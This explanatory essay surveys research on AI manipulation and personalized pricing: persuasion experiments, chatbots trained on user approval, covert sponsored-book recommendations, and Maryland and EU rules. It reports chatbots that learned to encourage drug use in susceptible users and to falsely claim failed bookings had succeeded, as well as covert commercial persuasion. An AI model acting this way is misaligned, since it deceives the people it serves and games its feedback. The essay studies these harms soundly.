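If a robot can tell that a woman doesn't know where her key is, it could also use this against her. Suppose the robot's maker earns a commission from a locksmith. The robot could let her search the right-hand drawer without telling her that the key is now in the left one, then offer to order a new key for $40.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decision by deliberately bypassing or weakening their ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion gives the person relevant facts and lets them judge for themselves. The robot's offer contains nothing false, but it is manipulative because it works only while the robot withholds a fact that would change the person's mind.

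A system that deliberately exploits someone's ignorance must detect what the person doesn't know or wrongly believes, choose a message or price that takes advantage of it, and gain when the person acts. Most studies test only one or two of these steps.

### Why unreliable detection can still pay

Systems often estimate people's knowledge only slightly better than a simple guess would (see earlier sections). This inaccuracy protects people less than it seems to, because a seller can profit even from a poor estimate.

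Suppose a shop buys a cable for $5, and another shop sells the same cable for $10. Eight in ten customers know the other shop's price and won't pay more than $10. The other two don't know it and would pay $25. If the shop has to charge everyone the same, its best price is $10, which earns it $5 per customer. At $25 it would sell to only two in ten and earn an average of $4 per customer.

Now suppose software predicts from each customer's behavior whether she knows the usual price, and is right 70% of the time both for customers who know it and for those who don't. The shop quotes $25 to those who seem not to know and $10 to the rest. It then earns an average of $5.90 per customer, 18% more than before. Of the customers quoted $25, 63% know the usual price and leave, but the shop loses only $5 on each of them and gains an extra $15 on each of the others. The shop earns more this way than with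 a single price as long as the software is right more than 57% of the time.

If the company with the leaked document had used a test about this accurate, most of the people it accused would have been innocent. The shop can tolerate the same errors because it loses little from them, as long as the customers who leave don't warn others.

### A game of selective disclosure

The most direct test of the first two steps is a game in Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. A persuader tries to get a target to choose policy A over B and C. Each policy affects three things, such as the speed of AI development and public trust in AI. The persuader knows all nine effects, and the target knows five. The target prefers C at the start and would prefer B if it knew all nine. It will choose A if it learns two particular effects and not the rest.

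The persuader could see what the target knew and wanted in "revealed" games, but had to find out in "hidden" games. The researchers compared human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The first kind of target was a program that always chose the best policy given what it knew, and that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The other targets were people, who used either their own preferences or ones the researchers assigned. The table shows how often the persuader won. A persuader who revealed facts at random would win at most 10% of the time.

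| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People, assigned preferences | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People, own preferences | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 could exploit a gap in the target's knowledge when told about it, but could not find one on its own. In the hidden games, o3 asked fewer questions than human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts.

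Against people, o3 won half of the hidden games with assigned preferences, even though it asked about what the target knew or wanted only 0.4 times per game. Human targets may have volunteered what they wanted to know, and some may have gone along with the persuader when doing so did them no harm. Going along rarely seems to have hurt them. Their choices were never worse for them than those the program would have made from the same information, and in 19% of games they were better.

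It is unclear how much o3 gained from seeing what human targets knew and wanted. The rise from 51% to 66% could be chance. The rise from 43% to 94% rests on only 41 games and is no longer statistically significant when the excluded games are added back. Newer models may also be better at detecting what people know and want, which o3 failed to do, since GPT-5 drew more accurate conclusions about its opponents than people did in the strategy games described earlier.

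### Chatbots trained for approval

A chatbot trained on users' thumbs-up ratings could learn to manipulate people even if nobody tells it to, because the training makes whatever earns approval more common, including flattery and lies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training small language models, mainly Llama-3-8B, in repeated rounds on ratings from simulated users.

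In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. Most users rated sound advice highly, but 2% gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the temptation. The model learned to encourage those users and to treat the others properly. This made the problem hard to notice, and the model did no worse than before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

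The model could tell users apart because it saw a short description of each one. Another language model had written these descriptions, with instructions to imply that the susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The model also targeted susceptible users when the descriptions didn't say they were gullible, so it could use other cues. The experiment therefore covers all three steps in simulation, although the model detected users' susceptibility rather than their ignorance.

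In a second setting, users did lack information. The chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave low ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It didn't need to detect which users were unaware of the error, because none of them could see it. The software-installing agent in Lang and colleagues' example learned to hide failures in much the same way.

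Williams and colleagues found no reliable remedy. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the therapy chatbot's manipulation, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the booking chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

The main limitation is that language models played the users. The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real people would. The researchers explain that repeated training on real users would be expensive and could be unethical. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, in which models trained on feedback from human evaluators learned to mislead those evaluators. Models trained this way usually know nothing about individual evaluators, so they can't target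 the susceptible ones.

A chatbot trained on simulated users may also learn to exploit quirks that real people don't have. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked real people for their opinion after each message from a persuasive chatbot, then had language models take those people's place. A language model judge rated how human each conversation and its changes of opinion looked, from 0 to 100, so the scores are rough. Real people scored 80.0, an ordinary language model scored 64.7, and a simulated person with an explicit network of beliefs, updated step by step, scored 81.3.

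### Persuasion with and without personal data

Experiments on real people mostly test the second step, choosing a message. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people each debated a social or political question for about ten minutes against GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received information on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

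When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people who didn't have them. The data are compatible with an increase of 26% to 161%. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts, the odds were 22% higher than in those human debates, a difference that could be due to chance. The article also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the facts than without them.

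Sixteen months later, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that last result because of a calculation error. The estimated advantage of GPT-4 with personal data over GPT-4 without it is 49%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 3% disadvantage to a 128% advantage. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than human opponents, but it doesn't establish that the personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive.

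*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They measured how far a conversation moved people's opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group without a persuasive conversation. Using personal data added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of using it added more than 1 point.

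Other changes mattered more. Telling a model to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a program on records of real people's changes of opinion and used it to pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. This added 2.3 points for the open models in one of the experiments. This method resembles the training in the therapy experiment, but it uses real people and treats changes of opinion as the reward.

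The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A chatbot that makes many claims, some of them false, exploits the ignorance of everyone who can't check them, so it doesn't need to find out what each person knows.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The 81% comes from comparing GPT-4 with human debaters, so it includes any general advantage GPT-4 has, while the 0.43 points comes from comparing models with and without personal data. The corrected comparison in the debate study had only 50 debates for each combination of opponent, information and type of topic, too few to distinguish a large benefit from none. The format may also matter, because GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage of the debates. In a longer conversation, even a model without personal data can respond to what someone says, which leaves less for the data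 to add.

Most such studies give models a person's traits, not inferences about what the person knows. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave models each participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, which may reveal a false belief. But the participants had written these down, so the models didn't have to infer them. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports mixed results from other studies. In one, messages that GPT-4 tailored to up to nine personal attributes did no better on average than a good generic message.

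Two newer experiments gave chatbots information from a person's behavior or earlier conversations. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the model received their heart rate and pupil size from a virtual-reality headset. People moved toward its position in 53% of the conversations with this data and 26% of those without it.

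However, when the chatbot had the signals, it was also told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. Those instructions alone might have made it more persuasive. Giving it the same instructions with someone else's heart rate would have tested this. Even if the signals helped, they are more likely to reveal stress or effort than what a person knows.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five days. Some of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a summary of the person's survey answers, and some had neither. People's views of the chatbot's competence, its usefulness and their closeness to it changed mainly with repeated use, not because of the personal data. The chatbots were meant to help, so the result is only indirect evidence about manipulation.

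### Sponsored products

Someone clearly gains when a chatbot sells things. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people who often read e-books choose a book to keep. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
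| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% |

Only 22% of buyers who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot without labels reported noticing any bias, as did only 15% of those who talked to the covert one. The experiment is strong evidence for the second step and, since a real sponsor would profit, for the third. It doesn't test detection, because the researchers kept the buyers from knowing which books were sponsored.

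The effect didn't depend much on this ignorance either. The warning and labels lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by less than six percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The buyers also may not have lost much. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as others to keep their book when the researchers offered them a dollar instead. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five points.

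### Personalized prices

A seller can exploit a buyer's ignorance through price, without any persuasion, as with the cable. But a person may be willing to pay more because she is rich, in a hurry or unaware of a cheaper option. The seller's software may learn only that people who behave in a certain way tend to pay more. The seller can then profit from ignorance even if the software never estimates what anyone knows, and the software's records wouldn't show which reason applied.

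The best-documented part is the use of personal data, which companies draw on widely to set individual prices, according to preliminary findings published in January 2025 by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) mentions location, browsing history and mouse movements as possible signals. Sellers are alleged to use such signals to find people who don't know the usual price, but there appears to be no documented case of this.

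Priyanshu and colleagues tested shopping assistants that work for the buyer. They gave 13 language models the same requests from 32 invented users and the same 200 options in each category, such as flights or health insurance. Eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The models could infer wealth from emails unrelated to the purchase. But when they had a full inbox to read, the gap in flight prices was on average a third as large as when they could look up the user's finances directly.

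Some of this may be reasonable, since a wealthy traveler might prefer a more comfortable seat. But the gap remained even when users asked for the cheapest flight. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had gaps of about $20. The models rarely mentioned that a cheaper flight existed. Giving a price limit in dollars nearly removed the gap for most of the more capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

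These assistants inferred a trait and gained nothing from their recommendations, so the first step is only partly present and the third is missing. If an airline paid them a commission, the third step would be present, and a user who hadn't seen the other options couldn't tell that she was overpaying.

### Laws against manipulation

Maryland was the first US state to restrict personalized pricing instead of only requiring sellers to disclose it, according to Morgan Lewis' *Maryland Enacts HB 895, Becoming First State to Restrict Personalized Pricing* (2026). The law firm says the law targets what legislators believed to be personalized pricing in the food sector, which does not establish how common the practice was. The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment had only a weak effect, which is some reason to doubt that disclosure alone would have been enough.

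Maryland's law on personalized food pricing took effect on October 1, 2026. Food retailers and delivery services may not use personal data to set a higher price for food that is exempt from sales tax, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). The exceptions include one for customers who consent (Inside Privacy, *Maryland Enacts Law on Personalized Food Pricing*). The state's attorney general enforces the law but must first give a business notice and 45 days to correct the problem. The law doesn't give shoppers a new right to sue, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Maryland Enacts Food Sector Personalized Pricing Law*.

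A grocer would probably break this rule if it charged a shopper more for bread because its software had inferred that she didn't know the usual price. A shop that did the same with cables would not break it, nor would an assistant that steered her toward an expensive flight.

The EU's AI Act covers all kinds of products, but its conditions are stricter. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned two practices:

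- Using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behavior. The techniques must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
- Exploiting vulnerabilities that come from a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, in a way that materially distorts behavior.

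Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. They cover a system that has this effect on behavior even if nobody intended it, so a company couldn't excuse a chatbot like the one in the therapy experiment by saying it had only trained the chatbot for approval. Encouraging a vulnerable person to take drugs could well meet the harm condition.

The second ban does not list ordinary ignorance as a vulnerability. To be prohibited, a system that exploits it would usually have to fall under the first ban, which requires significant harm, and a shop that charges someone $15 too much for a cable has probably not caused her that. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. The first ban mentions harm to groups, so a regulator might be able to count the losses of many customers together.
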